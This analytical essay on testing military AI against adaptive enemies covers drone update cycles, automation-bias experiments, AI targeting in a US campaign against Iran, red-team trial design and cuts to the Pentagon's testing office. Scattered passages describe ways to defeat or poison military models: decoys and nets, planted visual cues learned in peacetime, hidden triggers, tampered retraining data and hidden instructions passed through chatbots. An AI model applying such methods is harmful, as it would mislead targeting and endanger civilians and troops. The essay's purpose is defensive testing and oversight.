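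Checking is the step most likely to be cut short when everyone is in a hurry. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may start to flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. After an update meant to help it find striped trucks, a drone could then kill people in a delivery van. Checking need not take long, since The Fourth Law flies its drones every day in a field outside Kyiv, with an employee driving a battered car as the target. But a test that only checks whether the drone now finds striped trucks would not reveal the danger to the van.

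Software updates can be sent over a network, if there is one, but hardware has to be delivered, as the JDAM's improved guidance was to Ukraine. Helsing keeps a support chat with the crews who fly its drones, and its staff visit the front.

The reported times for parts of the cycle are scattered, and some come from people with a reputation to protect:

| Case | Interval | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
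| JDAM | From falling hit rates to improved guidance | About two months |
| JDAM | From improved guidance to a new low | About two months |
| Excalibur | From falling hit rates to a fix | No fix about a year later |
| Dazzle paint | From first reports of stripes to a new pattern | Days |
| American weapons generally | From problem to solution | Sometimes "hours or days", says a US official who gave no examples |

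Ukrainian officials disputed the last of these, describing a bureaucratic process and saying Washington never answered their feedback on Excalibur. Both accounts may be true of different weapons, since a fix can take anywhere from an afternoon for a change of tactics to months for a new antenna.

Suppose a system works for *a* days until the enemy defeats it, then stays defeated for *r* days until a fix arrives. In a long war, it works for a share *a* / (*a* + *r*) of the time. With 60 days for each, close to the JDAM's experience, that share is half. If engineers cut *r* to seven days, it rises to about 90%. Hegseth's phrase sets an odd standard, because an update cycle slower than the enemy's can still be useful, and even a much faster one leaves gaps.

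### A first clash with China

Now suppose the enemy has a countermeasure ready on the first day of a 30-day war. The system never works if repair takes 60 days, but it works for 23 days if repair takes seven. That is a reasonable result unless the first week's fighting decides the war. If testers had found the weakness in peacetime and engineers had the fix waiting, the system would work from the start. Fast repair therefore reduces the value of prior testing but does not eliminate it, and the reduction is smallest in a short war against a prepared opponent.

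Ukraine's update cycle also depends on combat data that the United States would not have at the start of a war with China. The Fourth Law trains its models on hours of footage of Russian vehicles in combat. American engineers have pictures of Chinese vehicles from parades, exercises and satellites, but the PLA could paint, cover or modify the vehicles on the first night. The first pictures of the altered vehicles would have to come from the fighting, and drones that couldn't recognise the vehicles would be poor at collecting those pictures.

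Working links may be even scarcer, and jamming can block the updates needed to counter it. In Ukraine, an engineer can take a train to within a few hours of the front, and crews can carry a laptop to a place with a connection. A drone unit on a Pacific island, or a ship keeping radio silence to avoid detection, might have no way to send recordings home or receive a new model.

China would also start with some knowledge from the war. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia "definitely" shares what it learns about Western weapons with China, and that China also monitors the war itself. He was guessing about the sharing, but the monitoring is almost certain. Ryan and Singer add that Chinese doctrine makes commanders personally responsible for deception plans, whereas Western armies usually leave them to staff officers. American companies are learning from the war too.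 The makers of the Hornet have probably learned more about jamming than they could have on any test range, but most of what they have learned concerns Russian jammers and trucks.

If a war with China lasted for years, these handicaps would shrink as engineers repeatedly collected data and restored links. The speed of repair could well matter more than earlier testing, as it arguably did in the radio war over Germany. The case for testing first therefore rests largely on the opening weeks.

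### Whether peacetime tests could have helped

Hegseth's supporters can reasonably reply that the HX-2 did almost perfectly in three countries' tests and then hit about a third of its targets in Ukraine, so another round of similar tests would have delayed the drone and found nothing. Use in combat is what improved Helsing's products. A Ukrainian sergeant told DW that the company's earlier drone, the HF-1, also performed poorly at first but hit more than 50% of targets around Pokrovsk after feedback from crews. The HX-2 later did well in an exercise in Lithuania under heavy jamming that defeated an American reconnaissance drone, according to InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026), which summarises a report by Die Welt. Helsing says it had substantially modernised the drone based on combat experience.

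Testers can't reproduce the particular pattern on a truck or the exact signal from a new jammer before the enemy has used it. But the failures that journalists have documented were much easier to foresee. Armies had known for decades that GPS could be jammed, and an American official said the Pentagon had anticipated that Russia would defeat some of its guided weapons. The catapult problem didn't involve an enemy. Trials with ordinary crews, bad weather and a strong jammer would probably have revealed most of the HX-2's problems, and the results in Lithuania came from such a trial.

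A small American experiment suggests that companies can improve their systems within days. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, invited five companies to a four-day trial in Alaska with simulated jamming. Most were flying their technology outside a laboratory for the first time. Their drones and radios struggled at first to hold targets and follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature, but several had made progress by the end. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that organisers wanted to see whether companies could return the next day with a better solution.

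The main obstacle was access. Few small companies can get onto a suitable range, and anyone who wants to jam GPS or communications in the United States needs approval under rules set by the Pentagon and two civilian agencies. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could greatly help both testing and speed by making those approvals quicker, although the civilian rules may be outside its power.

Trials like the one in Alaska also let the military rehearse the update cycle. A red team could repaint its vehicles without warning and time how long drones in the field take to recognise them again. The paint pattern would not match whatever China eventually used, but the exercise would show whether anyone noticed the misses, whether engineers could get the pictures they needed and whether the new model reached the crews. If Hegseth intends to rely on fast updates instead of prior tests, he needs evidence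 that American units can carry them out.

### Testers in combat units

Shanahan's suggestion that units test updates themselves is meant to keep the checking step without slowing the others. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he imagined soldiers wearing a special patch, like graduates of the Navy's Top Gun school, to show that they were qualified to test AI in their unit. He offered the idea tentatively ("Maybe something like that").

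Ukraine already does an informal version of this. Crews near Pokrovsk tested the HX-2 on real missions, reported its faults privately to the maker and said they would keep using it. But soldiers can give up on a weapon quickly. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of one that had failed in Ukraine that troops will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". A system fielded too early may therefore lose its users before an update can fix it, a risk that people who argue for speed rarely consider.

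A unit's own trials can catch only large changes. Suppose an update has accidentally cut a drone's hit rate from 70% to 50%, and the unit flies 20 practice attacks and accepts the update if at least 12 succeed. The faulty version would pass about a quarter of the time, and a sound version that still hit 70% would fail about 11% of the time. A drop to 10%, similar in scale to Excalibur's, would be obvious. Few units could spare the hundreds of flights needed to detect small losses, so a central team would still have to test each update on a large collection of recorded scenes. It could do this while the unit flew its 20 attacks.

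Local testers would also have advantages over any central team, because they know what the enemy in front of them did last week and can test against a captured truck draped in the netting they have just seen. If each unit accepts different updates, the fleet will become less uniform, so a single flaw is less likely to make all of it fail, but every later repair will be harder to distribute. Testing and accepting updates locally suits cheap drones that a crew can fly all afternoon. It would not work for a missile that a ship carries in small numbers and fires for the first time in battle, so such weapons need most of their testing before the war starts.

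## Dependence on fragile AI as a weakness of one's own making

A flaw in an AI system does little harm while troops have another way to do the job. Once they rely on the system, the same flaw can stop the job altogether. The loss from exploitation, L in the earlier inequality, therefore grows with reliance, even if the software stays the same and the enemy becomes no more skilful. An enemy who notices the reliance also has more to gain from finding the flaw.

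### More targets than people can check

AI can produce work much faster than people can check it. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives an illustration in which people alone identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. The system therefore generates about 180 times as many targets in a year, and no armed force is likely to employ 180 times as many reviewers.

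Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes the American targeting software Maven. According to Rudaw, he said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and took one person two weeks in 2026. At 40 hours a week, the 2003 work comes to about 50 to 100 hours per target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about ten minutes per target. Sankar has a commercial interest in making the software look fast, but even if the true time per target is several times longer, it leaves little time to check each one independently.

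Suppose an AI targeting aid nominates 1,000 targets a day and staff can check 100 of them, chosen at random. They remove every false target they check, and the force fires one missile at each remaining target. Normally 5% of the nominations are false. The enemy then sets out decoys, which push real targets off the list and raise the false share to 30%.

| Per day | Before the decoys | With the decoys |
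|---|---|---|
| False nominations | 50 | 300 |
| False nominations that staff remove | 5 | 30 |
| Missiles fired at false targets | 45 | 270 |
| Missiles fired at real targets | 950 | 700 |

The force wastes six times as many missiles but still attacks nearly three-quarters as many real targets as before. With 5,000 missiles, it could attack about 3,600 real targets instead of 4,800. A commander with plenty of missiles might carry on, but this would kill civilians if the false targets are houses rather than inflatable launchers.

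The commander could instead strike only targets that staff have checked, but that would leave about 70 real targets a day. The force must therefore choose between wasting more than a quarter of its fire and giving up nine-tenths of its attacks, even though the enemy has not damaged its software or missiles. A force that had kept more analysts could check more targets and give up fewer attacks.

Checking 100 targets is still useful as an alarm. Staff who normally find about five false targets would find about 30, and would know on the first day that something had changed. But decoys good enough to fool the software may fool people too. If 250 of the 300 false nominations were decoys and staff recognised only one decoy in five, they would find about ten false targets in their 100. Chance alone would produce ten or more about once in 35 days, so a busy staff could dismiss the first day as bad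 luck. They would probably notice within a week, but by then the force would have fired well over 1,500 missiles at false targets.

### The campaign against Iran

American forces are already working at about this scale. The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

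Officials said that Maven, which combines data from many sensors and intelligence reports, helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude within Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets for the first day, and that the programme has since reached 5,000 in a day. These figures may overstate how much the United States relied on AI, because its planners had years to list Iranian sites and would presumably have struck many of them anyway.

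Nobody seems to have tested the language model thoroughly for this work. An Anthropic official told Defense One, for *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), that the company had not validated the model as reliable for compiling target lists. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that tampering with such a system, or corrupt or outdated data in it, can feed directly into decisions to use force.

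An American strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. According to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026), the building had once been part of a military complex. If an old record put it on the target list, the mistake happened without enemy interference, but an opponent who could plant false records might cause the same kind of mistake deliberately.

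There appears to be no public evidence that Iran exploited a flaw in Maven or Claude. That is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and a destroyed decoy can look like a success from the air. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up with them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a Washington hearing in September. The campaign therefore shows how much American forces use AI, but not how well that AI would work against a rival that had prepared to deceive it.

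Reliance may also grow in ordinary staff work. In his January memorandum, Hegseth promised all three million of the department's military and civilian staff access to leading general-purpose models through GenAI.mil. Staff with access won't necessarily depend on the models, and much of the use is probably routine paperwork. But an office that drafts every intelligence summary with a chatbot could pass on an enemy's hidden instructions without anyone at headquarters noticing.

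### Many units using one system

Maven supported almost all of the American strikes on Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), and in March the Pentagon made it a long-term official programme. A shared system makes it easier to move information between headquarters, but it also risks a common-mode failure, since a trick that corrupts one headquarters' target list may corrupt them all.

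Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in March 2026 that his core concern about Anthropic was that military users might become too dependent on one untrustworthy tool. He gave the example of a rogue developer who poisons the model. The Pentagon declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, but its planners, including those in the Middle East, kept using them while it worked on replacements. An armed force can thus decide, rightly or not, to distrust a system and still be unable to stop using it quickly.

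In May the Pentagon began allowing leading models from eight companies on its most secret networks, up from one. That should limit the harm from a flaw in any one model, provided the others don't share it. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models has not grown to match. Using models from eight companies also won't help if all the models receive the same false data.

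### How readily people follow bad advice

A person who reviews a target protects against deception only if they are willing to overrule the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should cast doubt on it, would weaken that protection. Experiments have found different levels of this bias in military tasks.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which volunteers saw eight pictures flash past, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They had to recall the symbol shown with one of the pictures, then heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification 58%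 of the time, and the 423 people in the second did so 67% of the time. The robot's disagreement cut their accuracy from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

None of the volunteers had been selected for military experience, and they had little reason to trust their fading memory of a picture. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 Australian trainee officers watched videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels imitating those of an AI vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees had better evidence of their own than the volunteers, because they could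 see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and the researchers had also warned them about wrong labels. With only 81 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided ten times whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each decision. An AI program or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore be riskier than none, which matters if three million people receive a new tool with only brief training.

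Kahn and Horowitz later repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) estimate that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole, but that their results suggested training could reduce the bias.

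Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a greater problem than trust. That figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with participants, who then had no reason to change their answer.

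Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from the software than one based on information from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limits.

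The experiments are easier to reconcile if people defer to a machine mainly when they can't easily check its answer. Target reviewers would then be likely to defer, because they have little time and often see only the data that the software has selected. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load. Kahn and colleagues cite another, by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An enemy could therefore benefit from letting a system work well for months before deceiving it.

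None of these experiments measured how well people notice a target that the AI has missed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could only detect people following wrong advice, and an AI that misses a launcher hidden under netting gives no advice about it.

Researchers at Wharton found in January 2026 that users of language models spent less and less time scrutinising the answers and followed the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, according to Defense One. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which a chatbot that helped people write also shifted their opinions towards its suggestions. Neither finding comes from research on soldiers, but if they apply to staff officers, an enemy who biased a chatbot could influence what officers believe as well as what they write.

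Automation bias also can't explain the 900 unchecked targets in the earlier example, because the commander chose to strike them without any review. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected fighters in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Training individual operators wouldn't change a commander's decision.

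### Lost skills and the example of satellite navigation

Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with just 20, according to Kahn and colleagues. This can free the others for more useful work, but if the software fails, 20 people can't take over the work of 2,000, however skilled they are.

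Users' skills may also fade. There is little direct evidence from armed forces, and the idea of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers lose practice at hard ethical decisions, remains a theory. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres and found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Switching off a deceived system may therefore not restore the judgement its users had before.

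Armed forces have already gone through this process with satellite navigation. GPS was so cheap and accurate that older methods came to seem wasteful. In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the practice of working out a ship's position from the sun and stars. In 2010 the Coast Guard shut down Loran-C, a network of ground transmitters whose signals were far stronger than those from satellites and therefore harder to jam.

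As the danger of interference became clearer, some of the backups returned. The Naval Academy resumed lessons in celestial navigation in 2015, after a gap of 17 years, although the method needs only a sextant, an almanac and practice. Equipment was much harder to restore. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for satellite timing within two years, if it had the money, but the department missed the deadline.

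The United States was mistaken to give up the alternatives to GPS, but the history doesn't show that it should have delayed a system with such enormous benefits. The alternatives could do only part of the job. A navigator with a sextant can cross an ocean but can't guide a shell to within ten metres, and analysts with maps could replace only part of what Maven does. A backup may be less useful for AI than for GPS, because staff may not realise that they need it. Crews often know when jamming has cut off GPS, because the receiver loses its position. A deceived targeting aid is more like a spoofed receiver, which is harder to notice because it goes on producing plausible answers.

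### When trust collapses

Users may also react to a failure by abandoning a system that still works. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally highly reliable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation. The German bomber crews who abandoned their radio beams in 1940 reacted in a similar way.

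After the decoys appear, the aid in the targeting example still finds 700 real targets a day. If staff stop trusting it and go back to what they can check, the force loses far more attacks to distrust than to the decoys. An enemy might cause this with a single embarrassing deception, even one it could never repeat.

Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust in automated systems have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, tracking and identification errors by the automated systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two incidents that killed three friendly airmen. The crews' established practice was to leave the automatic settings on. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress,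 rejected its output.

Good test results could help users avoid both mistakes. A commander who knows that the aid is dependable on airfields but is fooled by inflatable launchers can keep using it for airfields. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). A poor test can therefore do harm. If testers never try decoys but tell users that the aid has passed, users may trust it more in the very situations an enemy will exploit.

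### The case for relying on AI, with backups

Refusing to rely on AI would also be a weakness, and an enemy would not have to search for it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get threat warnings to aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft can fly more than 100 miles in 20 minutes, so the older warnings could have arrived long after the crew had passed the missile battery. That improvement would be well worth occasional false warnings.

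Backups and human checks may also protect a system at lower cost than long tests, and they work against flaws no tester has imagined. In the earlier table, fielding the system at once was the better choice, even against a capable rival, when fast repair cut L from 100 to 30. A backup that cut L as much would justify the same choice.

Human review can defeat some attacks on the model. Researchers from the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagine a rival that paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, so that American models learn to look for the stars, then removes the stars when war begins. A person would still recognise the vehicles. The researchers recommend both keeping people involved and testing models against known attacks.

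Simple changes to procedure can make the reviewers more effective. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In the targeting example, staff could review 100 of the nominations this way each day and use the results to decide whether the other 900 can go unchecked. The commander could allow unchecked strikes while staff find fewer than ten false targets in the daily sample, and pause them at ten. That would preserve most of the system's speed on ordinary days and could limit a crude decoy attack to one day.

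The rule fails if reviewers can't recognise the decoys, and the only way to find out in advance is to slip known decoys into their work. A backup needs a similar trial. Headquarters can switch off the targeting aid during an exercise and count how many targets the remaining staff can handle. These tests examine the people and procedures around the AI, and they can take place while the system stays in service.

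Reliance usually builds up over time, so the most important time to test may be after fielding. For the capable rival in the earlier table, with a delay cost of 2 a month, six months of testing becomes worthwhile once L passes 40. L may be well below 40 for a new system that a few units use alongside their old one. It could pass 40 when headquarters reassigns the analysts or retires the older equipment, so commanders have good reason to require a test against a simulated enemy before either step.

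## What testing against an enemy finds, misses and costs

Before testing an AI system against a simulated enemy, testers have to decide what the enemy knows, what resources it has and how long it has had to prepare, because few systems would survive an attacker with a perfect copy of the system and unlimited time. These choices can determine the result. In Google's tests, for example, Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score only against the weaker attacker.

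### A trial from start to finish

Suppose an army wants to test a model that finds missile launchers in drone video. The testers might imagine an enemy with three months and $50,000 who has bought the same type of camera and downloaded the public model the contractor built on, but has never seen the finished version. They might then repeat the trial, assuming the enemy has stolen the finished version. The difference between the two results would show how much protection the army gets from keeping the model secret.

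The red team should begin with cheap deception, such as nets, mud, smoke and plywood launchers. Printed patterns and other calculated attacks can come later, if the imagined enemy could afford them.

Testing for attacks on the training data needs a different set-up. One tester can play a dishonest employee of the contractor and slip mislabelled pictures into a copy of the data, to see whether the contractor's checks catch them. Hidden triggers remain a problem. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls it "intractable to test against all possible triggers". It suggests fitting the system with a monitor that watches for falling performance, then using a simulated hidden trigger to make the model fail and checking that the monitor detects the failure. Such a monitor could still miss a trigger that makes the model overlook one launcher on one night.

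The committee also warns that an enemy can corrupt a model when engineers retrain it after fielding. Battlefield video used for retraining shows scenes the enemy helped to arrange. An army that relies on fast updates should therefore have its red team attack the updates as well as the original model.

The testers then measure the harm to the mission by counting launchers found, missiles wasted and friendly positions revealed. The invented results below show how many of 20 launchers a crew finds with and without the AI.

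| Condition | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 18 | 15 |
| Nets | 9 | 13 |
| Same nets, after engineers retrain the model | 17 | 13 |
| New nets, chosen to fool the retrained model | 12 | 13 |

If the trial ended after the third row, the testers would report that the engineers had solved the problem. The fourth row suggests that the model mostly learned to recognise one kind of net. The army could still field the model but warn crews not to rely on it where the enemy uses nets. With only 20 launchers, the difference between 12 and 13 means nothing, but the fall from 18 to 9 is large enough to act on. The testers should also check that the retrained model hasn't started to mistake lorries under tarpaulins for launchers.

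Pentagon policy has called for tests of this kind. Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. A trial that ends after the first fix doesn't meet that standard, because the simulated enemy has had no chance to adapt. The National Academies quote another clause, which makes the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, responsible for judging whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing, "including potential adversary action".

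The directive applies to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software such as Maven that proposes targets to a headquarters. The clause on DOT&E doesn't help with weapons the office doesn't oversee. The directive is also departmental policy rather than law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive it.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

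The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred consecutive frames of video last about ten seconds and amount to little more than one trial. If the 300 trials come from ten flights, and conditions hardly change during a flight, the testers have closer to ten independent results, and the limit rises to about 26%.

It also assumes that the trials fairly sample the conditions the system will meet, and an enemy will try to make sure they don't. A detector like the one in the earlier example, which misses 80% of launchers under a certain netting, could pass all 300 trials if none included that netting.

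Adding the netting to 1% of the scenes would help less than it seems, because the testers would see two or three failures in 300 scenes and might report a respectable failure rate of about 1%. Someone who suspected the netting and ran three trials with it would have a more than 99% chance of seeing the detector fail at least once. A few trials chosen by someone who thinks like the enemy can therefore reveal more than hundreds of representative ones. The representative trials are still needed to show how well the system works when nobody is interfering.

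### Searching where the enemy will search

A red team can also try the wrong tricks. Suppose there are 50 plausible tricks, five of which would work, and each side can try 20, chosen at random. Without any testing, the enemy has a 93% chance of finding at least one that works. Testers will find two of the five on average. Once engineers have blocked those two, the enemy still has a 79% chance of finding at least one of the other three.

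In this example, testing removes only about 15% of the enemy's chance of success, far less than the 60% assumed in the earlier inequality. It has a larger effect on the number of working tricks the enemy can expect to find, which falls by 40%, from 2 to 1.2.

Now suppose that both sides start with the easiest trick and work up to harder ones. The testers then find every trick the enemy would have found, and testing removes all the risk. Real contests fall between these extremes, so the value of testing depends heavily on how well the testers can predict which tricks the enemy will try.

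This is the best reason to try nets and mud first. It is also a reason for the red team to include people who read Chinese military journals and sales catalogues. The catalogue of a camouflage maker such as Yangzhou Spark may be a better guide to what the PLA would try than the latest research on calculated patterns.

### Cost and delay

Few figures have been published on the cost of testing military AI against an enemy. Some trials have been encouragingly short. The Marines needed about a day to beat DARPA's robot, and the jamming trial in Alaska took four days. But these were trials of prototypes, and testing a complete weapon with its radios, launcher and crew would take longer.

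Testing can delay a programme. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, noted that weapons programmes had named problems found in testing as a cause of delays. Hegseth could cite this to support the speed argument, but the problems existed before the tests, and fixing them usually costs more once the design is finished.

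GAO found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing throughout development. They involve testers early, try changes on digital replicas and keep asking users for feedback. Pentagon policy largely omitted these practices for the two procurement routes that account for most spending on weapons.

GAO made 13 recommendations for changing this. The Pentagon and the armed services agreed with seven and partly agreed with five, and the Navy rejected one about user feedback. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to finish revising its acquisition policies by January 2028, two years after Hegseth set his 30-day rule for new AI models.

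Wallin's *Safe and Effective* recommends shared simulation tools, which would spread the cost of testing across programmes. For example, ten programmes could test their drones against the same simulated Chinese jammer. But if the simulation left out something the real jammer could do, all ten would miss it. Programmes that share a simulator should therefore also hold some outdoor trials with a red team that is free to ignore the simulator's assumptions.

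Even short tests add up. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. If one red team spent three weeks on each, it would need almost 22 years, or 22 teams would need a year. By then, developers would have changed most of the models. Testing has to be graded by risk, perhaps along these lines:

| System | Harm if an enemy exploits it | Test before fielding |
|---|---|---|
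| Chatbot for routine paperwork | Small and easily corrected | Hours or days of automated attacks |
| Cheap attack drone | Moderate, because crews can switch to another type | Days outdoors with jammers, paint and decoys |
| Targeting aid for many headquarters | Large, because one trick could affect them all | Weeks of red-teaming, including decoys and false records |
| Ship defence first used in a major war | Possibly irreversible | Months of trials with a full simulated enemy |

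A grading scheme works only if someone notices when a system moves to a higher category. For example, a chatbot bought for paperwork may end up summarising intelligence, a task nobody tested it for.

### AI that searches for flaws

AI is making some kinds of testing much cheaper. For example, HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Then an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

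HAWK is a good example of testing before fielding. Nobody had deployed it, so withdrawing it was easy, whereas replacing a signature method already built into millions of devices could have taken years. It also shows that a clean record can be misleading, because two years of review by skilled people had missed the weakness.

The analogy with military AI is imperfect, because HAWK's designers had published exactly how it worked and cryptographers can check an attack by calculation. An AI system might generate a thousand ways to disguise a launcher, but someone would still have to hang the nets and fly the drone to test them. Searching with AI will probably help most with software, language models and simulated scenes, and least with physical conditions such as paint, dust and distance.

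If a similar search of a military model took 60 hours, it would delay fielding by two and a half days. Under the earlier inequality, with a capable rival and great harm from each month of delay, the search would be worthwhile if it removed just over 1% of the risk. At HAWK's price, the Pentagon could search all 378 of its AI uses for about $38 million.

Enemies benefit from the same fall in price. A small state or a militia may soon be able to afford an attack that once needed a team of specialists, so the need for testing would depend less on how capable the rival is. When a model is released publicly, both sides can start searching it for flaws on the same day. During Hegseth's 30 days, the Pentagon would have an advantage because it knows which models it plans to use and how, but only if it starts searching too.

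### The testing office since May 2025

Searches and trials do little good unless someone has the authority and staff to insist on them. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after troops suffered from weapons that failed in combat, such as the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The armed services run most of the trials, while the office oversees them and reports its findings to the defense secretary and Congress.

Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems rapidly. He expected to save $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes his explanation of the wider policy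 that November, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, he would rather buy some weapons that perform poorly than leave troops waiting for ones they need. This reasoning is weak because a badly tested weapon also endangers the troops who use it, especially if an enemy knows how to defeat it.

The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The loss of people was smaller than those figures imply, because only 106 of the posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the number of posts had recovered to 45. The recovery was uneven, as the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show:

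| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for May 2025 add up to 89 rather than 126, probably because they leave out units that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times reports that one of the abolished units had handled emerging technologies.

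The cyber unit, which would naturally examine stolen models and poisoned data, has regained nearly all its posts. The land unit has only about a quarter of its former posts, although nets, paint and decoys are mainly a problem for weapons used over land. Staff also told GAO that the office now lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which covers jamming. This may be the most worrying gap, given Excalibur's decline in Ukraine.

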